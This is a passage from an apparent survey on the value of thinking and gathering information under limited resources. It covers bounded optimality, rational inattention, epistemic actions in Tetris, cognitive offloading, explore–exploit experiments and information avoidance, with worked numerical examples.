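In 1991, the economist Barton Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, this regress of decisions about how to decide leads to a point where another level makes no difference. An observer can then describe the agent as having chosen the best way to decide, taking every level into account. The idea of thinking optimally under limits therefore need not be incoherent, but Lipman's result doesn't give a real agent a way to reach that point.

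A practical reply is to do one quick level of metareasoning and then stop. Suppose half the agent's decisions are like the choice between A and B, and in the other half the standard deviation is only 1. Settling B's value lowers the payoff by 0.50. An agent that never thinks averages 10, and one that always thinks averages 9.90. One that first checks which kind of decision it faces, and thinks only when the uncertainty is large, averages 10.15 before any deduction for the check. The check is worthwhile if it lowers the average payoff by less than 0.15. The Go program follows this approach, since its fixed formula and threshold take little time compared with the simulations they save.

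Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard in 1995, which they called bounded optimality. Instead of asking whether each thought or action is optimal, they ask which program is best for a given machine and environment:

best program = argmax over programs *p* that machine *M* can run of E[utility when *M* runs *p* in the environment]

Here "argmax" means the program that gives the largest value. That program might do some metareasoning or none, depending on whether the benefits of metareasoning outweigh the resources it uses. The agent only has to run the program, so it has nothing further to justify.

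This moves the regress to the designer, who must now decide how long to search for a good program, but it still helps. A designer who spends 1,000 units of effort on a program that will make a million decisions adds only 0.001 units of effort to each decision. Krause and Guestrin's method for chains works this way. A large computer works out the whole conditional plan and stores it in tables, and the small battery-powered sensor then looks up when to take its next reading.

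Compiling rules in advance has limits too. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that in the hardest problems, no amount of preparation is likely to make the best plan quick to follow. Bounded optimality requires only the best plan the machine can run, but finding that plan may be just as impractical. Rules tuned to one environment can also fail in another. An agent trained on decisions with little uncertainty would learn not to think, and would lose 0.29 each time it later faced a choice like the original one between A and B.

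The rules can also be written for people. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) starts from the same formal model of thinking and turns the policies a computer finds into short instructions a person can follow.

### Charging for thought by the bit

Another approach measures information processing in bits instead of listing individual computations. The economist Christopher Sims developed a version called rational inattention in papers from 1998 and 2003. The agent can choose any observation, but its payoff falls by a fixed amount for each bit of uncertainty the observation removes on average. It therefore attends closely to what matters for its decision and less closely to the rest.

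Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun applied a similar idea to action in 2013. Their agent starts with default probabilities p₀(a) of taking each action, which reflect habit or a lack of thought. It then chooses new probabilities p(a) to maximize:

Σₐ p(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × Σₐ p(a) × ln[p(a)/p₀(a)]

The second sum measures, in nats, how far the agent has moved from its defaults, and 1/β is the utility subtracted per nat for the thinking this takes. The best p(a) is proportional to p₀(a) × exp(β × U(a)). If β is 0, the penalty for thinking is infinite and the agent keeps its defaults. As β grows, the agent becomes an ordinary maximizer of expected utility.

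Suppose one action is worth 10 and another 8, the agent is equally likely to take either by default, and each nat of information processing subtracts 1 from its utility. Under the best policy, it takes the better action 88% of the time. Its average utility is 9.76, or 9.43 after subtracting 0.33 for the 0.33 nats it uses. Acting at random would give it 9.00, and always taking the better action would give it 9.31, because that requires 0.69 nats. The best policy therefore includes occasional mistakes, which become rarer as the difference in value between the actions grows.

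This approach seems to avoid the regress, because it has no separate step of deciding how to think. But the formula describes the result of limited thinking, not a procedure for it. A program that calculated exp(β × U(a)) for each action would already have every utility and could pick the highest. The formula therefore doesn't explain how an agent comes to act as if it had solved the problem.

Bits are also a poor measure of how hard a calculation is. Whether White can force a win from a given chess position is a yes-or-no question, so learning the answer provides at most one bit, but finding it could take longer than any player has. Copying a telephone directory involves many bits but hardly any thought. A penalty per bit is more suitable when the limit is on how much an agent can perceive, remember or transmit. When the limit is on calculation, Russell and Wefald's approach can penalize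 the steps the agent actually takes, but someone first has to specify those steps and what each is likely to reveal.

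## Can looking, asking or moving things save time, memory and thought?

When thinking is slow or unreliable, an agent can often get the answer by looking, asking or moving something instead. A shopper who can't remember whether there is milk at home can call and ask. Someone who wonders whether a sofa would look right under the window can push it there instead of imagining it. A cook who lays out the ingredients in the order of the recipe doesn't have to remember which have already gone in. Each action replaces some mental work, and is worthwhile only if it uses fewer resources or leads to fewer mistakes.

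### Comparing memory with the world

Suppose that a method of finding an answer takes time *c* and gives a wrong answer with probability *e*, and that acting on a wrong answer wastes an amount of time *L*. The method's expected loss is:

Expected loss = c + e × L

The agent should use the method with the smallest expected loss. Finding the answer outside is better than working it out inside if:

c(outside) − c(inside) < [e(inside) − e(outside)] × L

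In other words, the extra time has to be less than the time that the avoided mistakes would have wasted.

In an example with invented numbers, a traveller at an airport saw her gate number an hour ago. Recalling it takes 2 seconds, and she is wrong 10% of the time. Asking an attendant takes 20 seconds, and the attendant is wrong 2% of the time. Walking to the departures board takes 60 seconds, and the board is always right. The table gives her expected loss in seconds.

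| Time wasted by a wrong gate | Recall it | Ask | Walk to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 12 | 22 | 60 |
| 900 seconds | 92 | 38 | 60 |
| 14,400 seconds (a missed flight) | 1,442 | 308 | 60 |

If the gates are close together, she should rely on her memory. If a mistake would mean a long walk back, she should ask, and if she might miss her flight, she should go to the board. The same rule applies to other resources, such as memory, if keeping the number in mind makes her forget something else. The same choice arises when a language model can either answer from its training or search for a document, which a later section covers.

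### Tetris players who move before they plan

In the video game Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall down the screen one at a time. The player can slide a falling piece left or right, turn it by 90 degrees, or drop it at once. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when incomplete rows fill the screen. Time is short, so players have good reason to avoid unnecessary keystrokes. It is also easy to see whether a keystroke brings a piece closer to its final position.

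Kirsh and Maglio (1992), in *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action*, used a program to record every keystroke and the state of the game for more than 30 Tetris players. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, compared human play with RoboTetris, a program they wrote to follow the standard theory of skill. RoboTetris identifies the piece, chooses a place for it, works out the shortest sequence of keystrokes, and only then moves.

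Pieces appear in random orientations, so a player who planned first would turn a piece with four orientations 1.5 times on average. People turned each type of piece more often than they would have if they had planned first. They also started turning pieces early. With L-shaped pieces, one player in the 1992 report made six single turns within 200 milliseconds of a piece's appearance, well before he could have identified it.

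Kirsh and Maglio doubt that players were simply acting on a first guess and correcting it later. Pieces in the game turned in only one direction, so a player who turned a piece too far had to turn it up to three more times, which took between 75 and 750 milliseconds. If early guesses were so often wrong, a good player would do better to wait before turning the piece.

They propose that many of these moves are epistemic actions, which can reduce the memory that thinking needs, the number of steps it takes, or the chance of a mistake. For example, leaving a key in a shoe gives a person one less thing to remember, and roughly sorting the nuts and bolts before assembling a machine makes them faster to find later.

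The main evidence for a saving in steps is a comparison of speeds. A keystroke can turn a piece by 90 degrees in as little as 100 milliseconds, while Kirsh and Maglio estimate that turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. Their estimate comes from a pilot test in which three players saw two pieces side by side and judged whether they were the same or mirror images. The measured times therefore also include taking in both shapes and pressing a button. For L-shaped pieces, the plotted average times all lie between 600 and 1,300 milliseconds and rise in roughly a straight line from no turn to a half turn, so a quarter turn adds at most about 350 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio allow 200 milliseconds for choosing the key, which brings the physical turn to about 300 milliseconds. If turning the piece on the screen saves any time, it saves much less than the original comparison suggests.

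They argued that turning pieces on the screen saves memory, but they didn't measure the saving. A player who turns pieces mentally has to remember the turned shape, the gap it might fill, and which combinations she has already tried. If she turns the piece on the screen, she can see the shape instead of remembering it.

The clearest example of an action to avoid mistakes is moving a piece to the wall. Players slid the piece to the side of the screen and back before about 1% of drops, apparently to count the squares to the correct column. The column is harder to judge when a piece is far above its landing place. The table gives the average height of drops, in squares.

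| | Intermediate players | Advanced players | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drops | 13.2 | 13.7 | 15.7 |
| Drops after a move to the wall | 19.0 | 19.3 | 20.1 |

The piece keeps falling while the player moves it to the wall and back, which by itself would make these drops lower than the others. They were instead 4 to 6 squares higher, so players probably made the move when they had most reason to check.

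### Hidden facts and facts that are hard to use

In Kirsh and Maglio's version of Tetris, a piece enters from the top one row at a time, so at medium speed the player needs about half a second to see all of it. Turning it early reveals the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Some pieces look alike while partly hidden but enter in different columns, so a player who knew the columns could tell them apart without turning them. Others look alike and enter in the same column. Players were more likely to turn the pieces that shared a column, and they turned those in different columns no more than pieces whose shape was already obvious. In interviews, no player had noticed that the columns differed, but they had evidently learned when turning a piece early would help identify it.

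Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, object that an early turn doesn't fit Kirsh and Maglio's definition because it doesn't replace any mental work. Before the turn, no amount of thought could have identified the piece. The objection is fair, since Kirsh and Maglio's summary describes epistemic actions as uncovering information that is either "hidden or hard to compute mentally", and hidden information is different from information that is hard to compute.

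The standard value of information covers hidden facts, so a player could use it to value a turn made before the whole piece is in view, as the student did with her test drive. It doesn't cover facts that are only hard to compute. Once the whole piece is in view, how it would look after another turn follows from what the player can already see. The benefit of that turn is therefore a value of computation, like the benefit of working out whether 8,633 is prime. An agent can treat turning the piece as another way to do the calculation, with its own time and error rate.

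Kirsh and Maglio explain why this makes the benefit harder to estimate. We can use Howard's method to value a shopper's next visit to a camera shop without knowing how the shopper thinks. But the value of turning a Tetris piece half a second after it appears depends on what the player is working out at that moment and how she does it.

The move to the wall lies between the two cases. The piece's column is in plain view, so a perfect observer would learn nothing by counting, but a real player can judge the column only approximately by eye and more accurately by counting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misplaced piece loses 100 points, a check always prevents this, and the time a check takes is worth 3 points. If the player misjudges the column 5% of the time when dropping a piece from high up, checking gains 5 − 3 = 2 points on average. If she misjudges it 1% of the time from lower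 down, checking loses 3 − 1 = 2 points on average. She should check only the high drops, which is roughly what the players did.

Early turns and moves to the wall also help to answer an objection. Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, argues that epistemic actions overlap so much with "pragmatic" ones (Kirsh and Maglio's term for goal-directed actions) that the distinction is suspect, and that there may be no strong sense in which pragmatic actions are a type of action at all. The two do overlap, since a player who turns a piece towards its final orientation brings it closer to its place and may also recognize it sooner. Kirsh and Maglio accept that it is often impossible to say how much each effect matters.

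But moving a piece away from its intended column doesn't help position it, and turning a piece before knowing what it is cannot be part of a plan for placing it, so the two functions are distinct, even if most actions serve both. An agent can value both together when choosing an action, as a POMDP planner does.

### Slips, habits and changes of plan

Extra moves might also be accidents. Maglio and Kirsh examined this possibility in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* (1996) with two people who had never played Tetris. Each practised for about 20 hours, and together they made about 40,000 keystrokes. Maglio and Kirsh counted a turn as extra if it was not on the shortest path to the piece's final position. They compared only the slow parts of games, which both players reached at every stage. The one player whose extra turns they report in detail made them with 4% of pieces as a beginner,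 5% at an intermediate stage and 7% at the end of his practice.

Maglio and Kirsh give several reasons to think that the extra turns were not mistakes. The turns were more common with some shapes than with others, whereas slips of the finger should affect all shapes alike. They were no more common when the piece's mirror image would have fitted well, so the player was probably not confusing the two. They also came early. In games at the final stage, pieces with extra turns first reached their final orientation after about 0.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the others. Maglio and Kirsh infer that the player was still deciding and kept turning the piece to help himself choose.

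The test with mirror images is convincing, but the other two are weaker. A shape that needs several keystrokes gives more chances for a slip than a shape that needs at most one. A player who taps the key quickly is also more likely to go past the right orientation. The player's keystrokes became faster with practice, so his slips could have become more frequent.

Habit explains these turns and moves less well, because a player acting out of habit would make them whether or not they helped. The early turns depended on whether the piece was ambiguous, and the moves to the wall depended on its height.

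Destefano and colleagues tested the claim about skill on a much wider range of players. They ran Tetris tournaments at a fan convention in two successive years and collected 173 games from 59 people, whose best qualifying scores ranged from 867 to 236,305. A program searched the games for five kinds of move that might be epistemic:

- sliding a piece both left and right
- sliding it all the way to a wall and then back
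- sliding it to a wall and leaving it no more than three squares away
- turning it both clockwise and anticlockwise
- turning it through more than all its possible orientations

All five became rare among the best players. None of those who scored over 100,000 moved a piece to the wall and back in more than 2% of cases. One player placed 1,281 pieces in a single game and scored 1,023,941. He never moved a piece to the wall and back. He once turned a piece through more than all its orientations, and he turned pieces both ways five times.

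The two studies may describe different stages of learning. Destefano and colleagues estimate that Maglio and Kirsh's learners would have scored no more than about 10,000 after 20 hours. In the tournament data, sliding both ways and turning too far became more common at first as scores rose, then less common. The substitution rule can explain the later decline. With practice, players judge more quickly and accurately in their heads, so an extra keystroke saves less.

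Changes of plan could produce the same pattern. In an example from Destefano and colleagues, a player slides a T-shaped piece three squares to the right, apparently notices a better place, and then moves it all the way left, where it clears two rows. Beginners may have few plans to change, and experts may choose well at once. Keystrokes alone can't distinguish changes of plan from epistemic actions, so Destefano and colleagues planned to use eye-movement recordings to tell them apart.

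Their method could also have missed some epistemic actions. Pieces in their version appeared whole, so players could not gain anything from rotating them early. The program also did not count rotations that gave a useful view on the way to the final orientation. Their results are still strong evidence that wasteful-looking moves are not a mark of great skill in Tetris. Maglio and Kirsh's claim holds, at most, for roughly the first 20 hours of practice.

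### Does an extra look repay the time it takes?

Maglio, Wenger and Copeland (2003), in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, tried to compare the benefits and costs directly. Fifteen students watched sequences of five to seven falling pieces, each visible for a quarter of a second. At the end they saw a piece above a board and had to say whether it would fit, either as it was or after one turn. Some sequences included a preview of the piece, the board or both. The students answered in 528 milliseconds on average with a preview and 673 without one.

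Maglio and colleagues measured the benefit of a preview by estimating how likely a student who had not yet answered was to answer in the next instant. A preview raised this rate by 37.8%. They estimated the time lost to extra turns by timing students as they pressed a key on an unexpected instruction, then doubling the result to allow for one extra turn and its correction. They expressed this time as a percentage of the 4.4 seconds that each trial lasted. The benefit was larger than the loss in every condition, especially when more time passed between the preview and the decision.

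These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is an increase in a rate and the second is a share of a fixed period. A preview saved 145 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio's players needed at least 75 milliseconds between keystrokes and took about 250 on average, so two extra keystrokes would take at least 150 milliseconds and about 500 on average. Even at the fastest speed, the extra look would take slightly more time than it saves. It could still be worthwhile if players think while they press the keys, or if it prevents mistakes. The students also didn't have to do anything to get their previews, so the experiment cannot show whether people ask for a preview when it is worth having. Previews helped more when they had the same orientation as the final view, but an extra turn shows the piece in a different orientation.

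Another experiment removed the time pressure of a falling piece. In *Interactive Skill in Scrabble*, Maglio, Matlock and colleagues gave 20 students seven letter tiles and five minutes to call out as many words as they could. Each student did this once when allowed to move the tiles and once when not, with different letters each time. They averaged 20.7 words when they could move the tiles and 19.3 when they could not.

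With the letter set EMTGPEA, students who could move the tiles found 23.3 words and those who could not found 16.0. With RDLOSNA, they found 18.1 and 22.6 respectively, but this difference was not statistically significant. Maglio and colleagues suggest that moving the tiles helps when words are hard to find. EMTGPEA yields fewer words than RDLOSNA, and its words are much rarer in English.

The design allows a simpler explanation. No student had the same letters twice, so the ten who could move the tiles for EMTGPEA were the same ten who could not move them for RDLOSNA. The next table shows the results by group.

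| | Could move the tiles | Could not move the tiles |
|---|---|---|
| First ten students | 23.3 (EMTGPEA) | 22.6 (RDLOSNA) |
| Other ten students | 18.1 (RDLOSNA) | 16.0 (EMTGPEA) |

One group may just have been better at finding words. The experiment best supports a small average benefit from moving the tiles, since the two groups found 0.7 and 2.1 more words when they could do so. Students who hardly moved the tiles usually said they could rearrange the letters faster in their heads. They may have been right, because they did about equally well whether or not they could move the tiles.

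### Notes, reminders and forgetting

Psychologists study this kind of substitution under the name "cognitive offloading", which means using the body or the surroundings to reduce the demands on one's mind. Much of the research since 2025 concerns reminders. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments in which reminders cut memory errors to a tenth or less, and studies of everyday life in which external aids greatly improved memory performance. It also notes that each reminder takes a little time and effort, so setting one for every routine task would take too much of both. If a reminder takes 10 seconds to set and forgetting a task would waste 10 minutes, the reminder is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of forgetting by more than 1 in 60.

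People respond to these benefits and drawbacks. According to *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, they set more reminders as a task becomes harder, and take into account the drawbacks of offloading. In one experiment cited there, participants had to copy a pattern of coloured objects that they could see only by opening a window on the screen. They could choose to look more often so that they had less to remember.

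*Get the unbalance right* summarizes evidence that people tend to offload more than they need to, especially if an earlier task allowed it. People with less confidence in their own performance also appear to offload more. The traveller at the airport shows why confidence matters. Suppose she feels sure of the gate on half her trips and is wrong on 1% of them, and feels unsure on the other half and is wrong on 19% of them. If a mistake wastes 900 seconds and she asks only when she feels unsure, she loses an average of 25.5 seconds per trip. If she never trusts her memory and always asks, she loses 38 seconds.

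Offloading can also weaken memory. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* notes that people remember offloaded information less well, much as they do when an experimenter tells them they may forget something. A leading explanation for forgetting after such an instruction is that people stop trying to learn what they no longer need. *Between Alarms and Scheduling* describes a finding that people who no longer had their photographs remembered the objects they had photographed less well than objects they had only looked at. It also says the evidence on whether offloading helps memory is mixed.

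*Let it go* discusses how performance suffers when people unexpectedly lose reminders they had learned to trust. They may have put less effort into remembering, relied on the reminders as cues for recalling something they still knew, or been surprised by their absence. Letting go of information can be useful while it remains stored elsewhere. In an experiment by Storm and Stone, cited in the study of short-term memory and practice, saving one list of words on a computer reduced its interference with learning a new one.

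Someone who will need the same fact repeatedly should therefore consider more than the time a single lookup takes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that checking a door code in a notebook takes 15 seconds each time, while learning the code takes 60 seconds once and 2 seconds per use after that. Learning the code saves time overall if it will be used at least five times. If the notebook is missing one time in 20 and being locked out wastes 10 minutes, relying on the notebook takes an average of 45 seconds per use instead of 15. Learning the code then saves time if it will be used more than once.

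## Do people gather the right amount of information?

To judge whether someone looked too little or too much, an experimenter needs to know the right amount. The experimenter can calculate it if the game sets a price for each look. If a look takes only time, the right amount depends on what that time is worth to the participant, which the experimenter usually doesn't know. Many experiments therefore test only whether people look more when they have more reason to.

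### Exploring when there is time to use the result

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) introduced the Horizon task, now the standard experiment, in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*. A player faces two slot machines that pay between 1 and 99 points, and one pays more on average than the other. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, and the player then has either one free choice or six. A player with only one free choice can't use what she learns from it.

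In half of the games, players must first play one machine three times and the other once. Players who seek information should then pick the less-known machine more often in long games, where six choices remain, than in short games, where one does. In the other half, players must first play each machine twice, so neither choice is more informative. A player who then picks the machine with the lower average gives up points and learns nothing extra, so players who do this more often in long games are choosing more randomly. Wilson and colleagues found that information seeking and randomness both increased in long games, and concluded that people can control both.

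This comparison uses only the first free choice. By the later choices, players have mostly played the machine they think is better, so it is hard to separate their opinion of a machine from how well they know it.

The best policy also prefers the less-known machine in long games. Suppose two choices remain, payouts vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the player knows only the results of the four dictated plays. She should try the less-known machine first unless its average so far is more than about 1.3 points below the other's. With one choice left, she should choose the machine with the higher average. In a later version of the task, 39 people chose the better machine more often as each game went on, but remained well below the best policy. People therefore explore at the right times in this task, but it is still unclear whether they explore the right amount.

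That later version also included games in which the machines took points away. Exploration increased from short to long games by the same amount as it did with gains. But players picked the less-known machine more often in games with losses than in games with gains, even with one choice left, when they could not use the information. In games with gains, they seem to have expected unfamiliar machines to be worse than they had looked so far, and in games with losses, to be better.

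In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) gave the Horizon task to 236 people and repeated it six weeks later with 175 of them. The increase in information seeking appeared in both sessions, but the change in how closely choices followed the machines' average payouts appeared only in the first.

Individual scores were unstable. On a scale where 1 means that people keep exactly the same positions relative to each other, information seeking scored 0.30 and the other measure 0.11. Both measures are differences between two conditions, and such scores are usually unreliable. People who sought more information in the Horizon task were only slightly more likely to do so in two other slot-machine games (correlations of 0.12 and 0.17). In one of those games, the payouts of four machines drifted over 200 plays, and people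 on average avoided the machines they were unsure about. The Horizon result is therefore better evidence of how people behave on average than of a lasting trait in individuals.

Choosing at random some of the time can be a sensible strategy for someone who can't calculate the best choice. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that this strategy, done correctly, can come close to the best performance. But choices that look random may follow a rule that the experimenter has missed. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for such rules in about 1.27 million plays by 1,392 people. Their neural networks predicted choices better than the usual model did, but were still less accurate in long games than in short ones. This makes a simple hidden rule unlikely, but it doesn't rule out causes that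 the record of play doesn't capture, such as a wandering mind.

### How many samples are enough?

Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev (2004) gave 100 students six choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read a description of each gamble. The others could press two unlabelled buttons to draw outcomes from the gambles as often as they liked before choosing. The draws were free, but the median student stopped after 15 draws, or about seven per gamble.

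In one problem, students chose between 3 for sure and a 0.1 chance of 32. Of those who read the description, 48% took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who sampled. Seven draws from the gamble have a 48% chance of never producing the 32, so many of the students who sampled probably never saw it.

If time doesn't matter, stopping after 15 free draws is too early, but the resulting mistakes were small. The risky gamble is worth 3.2 on average, so choosing the sure 3 loses only 0.2, and no wrong choice in the six problems loses more than that. Someone who draws seven times from the risky gamble and goes by the average loses about 0.1 compared with someone who knows the true odds, so further sampling could gain them at most that much. The students couldn't have known in advance that they had so little to gain, because the gamble might have included a large loss that seven draws would often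 miss.

Edward Vul, Noah Goodman, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2014) argued in *One and Done?* that taking very few mental samples can be the best policy when sampling takes time from later decisions. A person imagines possible answers, each with the probability her beliefs give it, and chooses the one that comes up most often.

In a simple version of the argument, each question has two possible answers. The probability that the first answer is right varies from question to question and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows how many right answers a person gives in 1,000 units of time, where one unit is the time it takes to draw one sample.

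| Samples per question | Right answers | Per 1,000 units, if answering takes 10 | Per 1,000 units, if answering takes 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 60.6 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 47.6 | 11.0 |

Even with unlimited samples, a person would answer only 75% of questions correctly, because their beliefs are uncertain. The first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement. Taking one sample per question is best when answering takes between 3 and 39 times as long as taking a sample.

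The argument only partly justifies Hertwig's students in stopping early. It assumes that people spend the time they save on more decisions of the same kind, but the students had only six problems, so stopping early just let them finish sooner. Their draws also gave them new information about the gambles, while mental samples only use beliefs a person already has.

When each observation has a stated price, the right number to buy doesn't depend on guesses about how people value their time. Mordechai Juni, Todd Gureckis and Laurence Maloney (2016) asked people to touch a hidden target on a screen. People could buy dots scattered around its centre to help locate it, but each dot reduced the reward for a hit. They bought more dots than the best policy would under one set of prices, and did not differ significantly from that policy under another. Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards (1966) let people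 either watch which of two events occurred or bet on it without seeing the result, and people watched more often than they should have. So people don't always stop too early, and the small samples they take when sampling is free don't show that they generally undervalue information.

### Planning by clicks

People planning a route must decide which possibilities to think about, but an experimenter can't see those thoughts. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes Mouselab-MDP, a method that records clicks instead. Participants see a map of locations that each hide a gain or a loss, and they click on a location to reveal its value before choosing a route. Each click stands in for a step of thought, so a computer can compare the clicks with the best policy for the same problem.

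In the first of four large experiments with this task, 95 people each planned 25 routes of three moves. The map hid 16 payoffs, each equally likely to be −10, −5, 5 or 10. Participants could click a location to reveal its payoff, but only if it was next to the start or to a location they had already revealed. Clicks were free, but participants had to wait three seconds after each one.

On average, people earned 4.94 points more per route than they would have by clicking at random, and 0.92 points less than the best policy earns with the same number of clicks. Two points were worth one cent, so the shortfall was less than half a cent per route.

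The best policy is usually to look further along the most promising route so far. People did this with 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking and between 74.6% and 100% for the best policy, depending on how much a click costs. Under the best policy, the search also tends to end when one route is clearly ahead of the next best. People responded to this lead too, but much less strongly than they should have.

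These comparisons take the number of clicks as given. The three-second wait had no stated value in points, so the researchers estimated one for each participant from that person's own clicks. The model therefore does not distinguish a participant who clicked rarely out of laziness from one who valued her time highly. Participants' pay provides an estimate that doesn't depend on their clicks. They earned an average of $3.93 for 22.5 minutes, and at that rate three seconds is worth about 1.7 points. The best policy makes some clicks at any value up to 3.75 points, so it would still click at this one. In the version with a fee for each click, the experimenter knows at least the monetary part of the cost.

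In the second experiment, 298 people received different kinds of maps, each with four separate routes of five steps. When the large gains and losses were all on the first step, the best policy was to check the start of every route. When they were all on the last step, the best policy was to follow one route to its end before trying another. People changed the order of their clicks to suit the map.

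In the third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere. When large payoffs lay at the end, they usually clicked there first, as they should. But when payoffs were the same size everywhere, 92.4% of the time they clicked on a location whose predecessor they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the best policy. They lost little by thinking forward. In a fourth experiment, 93 people planned road trips by typing in the names of cities to see hotel prices. They again mostly looked forward, and made exceptions more often when doing so was more valuable.

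People can evidently plan well in small problems when they get plenty of practice and prompt feedback. The display also kept every revealed payoff on screen, so they didn't have to remember them. Larger problems may be different. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* notes that many planning studies have used problems simple enough for a person to search completely, and that it is still unclear how people solve more complex ones.

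### Paying for news that changes nothing

Tversky and Shafir (1992) asked students to imagine being offered a cheap holiday in Hawaii just after a difficult exam. They could buy it, decline it, or pay $5 to keep the offer open for two days. One group imagined that they had passed, another that they had failed, and a third that they would get their result in two days.

| Imagined result | Buy now | Decline | Pay $5 to wait |
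|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Not yet known | 32% | 7% | 61% |

A student who would buy the holiday after either result gains nothing from waiting. The percentages suggest that many such students were still willing to pay to wait, but they can't prove it because each student saw only one version. Some may have wanted the holiday only as a celebration and others only as a consolation, and both groups had reason to learn the result first. About 30% also paid to wait when there was no result to wait for. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 890 people, some of whom saw one version and others every version, and again found that people were more willing to pay when the result was unknown.

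People sometimes pay for information that cannot change their decision. One possible explanation is that they haven't worked out what they would do in each case, so they don't notice that they would make the same choice either way. Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter (2010) tested this in *Paying for Confidence*. Their participants paid to learn how likely their decision was to turn out right, though the information could not change which decision was best. Further versions of the experiment gave little support to the idea that people had failed to think ahead or were paying to save themselves thought. Eliaz and Schotter concluded that people wanted to feel more confident when they made the choice.

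Curiosity is another explanation. Min Jeong Kang and colleagues (2009) found that people spent scarce tokens or waiting time to see the answers to trivia questions, and spent more on the questions that made them more curious. Trivia answers are rarely useful, but curiosity could still be useful overall, since people seldom know which facts they will need.

Such an urge can lead people astray, as it did the agent that kept looking at a playing card instead of opening the tiger's doors. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, 57 people searched for a hidden goal with no reward or feedback on the way. They learned to avoid traps, but were drawn to a part of the environment where their actions had random results. During the first search, they spent more time there in the second half than in the first. In later rounds, however, they did respond to the stakes.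 People whose known goal was worth 2 Swiss francs generally searched for longer than those whose goal was worth 4, much as Weitzman's rule for search recommends.

### Refusing news that would help

In *Information Avoidance* (2017), Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein review cases in which people know that information is available but prefer not to have it, even when it's free. Investors, for example, check their portfolios less often after the market falls. I. J. Good proved that free information can't lower an agent's expected utility, but his theorem assumes that utility depends only on the outcomes of the agent's choices. Golman and colleagues argue that people also care directly about what they believe.

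To include this, let f(p) be how pleasant it is to live with a probability *p*, and let *p′* be the probability after the news. The full value of the news is then:

Value of information + E[f(p′)] − f(p)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has a 0.2 chance of carrying a disease. Living with that uncertainty has a utility of −2 for her, knowing she is ill would have a utility of −50, and knowing she is well would have a utility of 0. A perfect test would give her beliefs an average utility of 0.2 × (−50) = −10, which is 8 lower than without the test. If early treatment is worth 30 to someone who is ill, the test has an ordinary value of 0.2 × 30 = 6, so she refuses it. If treatment is worth more than 40, she takes the test. Uncertainty might bother another woman more, with a utility of −20. The test would then raise the average utility of her beliefs by 10, and she would pay for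 it even if there were no treatment.

The same idea can therefore explain both paying for useless news and refusing useful news. This is also its weakness, because some choice of *f* will fit almost any behaviour. It becomes testable when an experiment changes how pleasant or painful the news is likely to be. In one such study, *Fantasy and Dread*, Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff (2017) found that people were more likely to pay to learn a lottery result early when the prize was larger, although they couldn't use the news. In a second experiment, people could pay to avoid a test for one of two herpes viruses, and they were three times as likely to avoid the test for the more feared virus. Simple curiosity would not predict that people avoid the more frightening news.

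People also avoid news that would make them feel obliged to do something. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When participants knew that taking $6 left another person with $1 and taking $5 left that person with $5, 74% took the $5. In another version, participants didn't know which choice was better for the other person, but could find out for free with one click. 44% did not click, and when the payoffs were the same as in the first version, only 38% took the $5. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined experiments of this kind with a total of 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided the information.

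If the participants cared only about money, the click was no use to them and skipping it was not a mistake, but if they cared about the other person, it was useful and they gathered too little information. The drop in generosity suggests a mixture of the two motives, in which people will be fair if they know the facts but prefer not to know them.

### Do limited resources explain the departures?

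*A resource-rational analysis of human planning* describes the general method of assuming that people use limited cognitive resources rationally, then working out which strategies they should follow. The danger is that researchers can choose the limits to match the behaviour. For example, they can explain why people sample a little or a lot by adjusting how much time or effort they assume each sample takes.

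Some evidence avoids this circularity. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* cites four studies in which people explored less under time pressure or while keeping something else in mind. Witte and colleagues found that people with more working memory scored higher on the study's combined measures of exploration. We would expect both results if exploring takes mental effort, although the second could also mean that some people are better at laboratory tasks.

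*The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (2020) reports a stricter test. The experimenters used a model to calculate how much planning each of 50 mazes required before the first move, assuming that people work out only the details they need at the time. They then recruited 50 people and timed how long each one waited before moving. The model's estimates predicted these times better than any of seven alternatives, including the length of the shortest path and the number of squares that a standard search program examined. Harder mazes may differ in other ways too, but the model's settings came from an earlier simulation rather than the participants' answers, which left little room to fit the model to the times afterwards.

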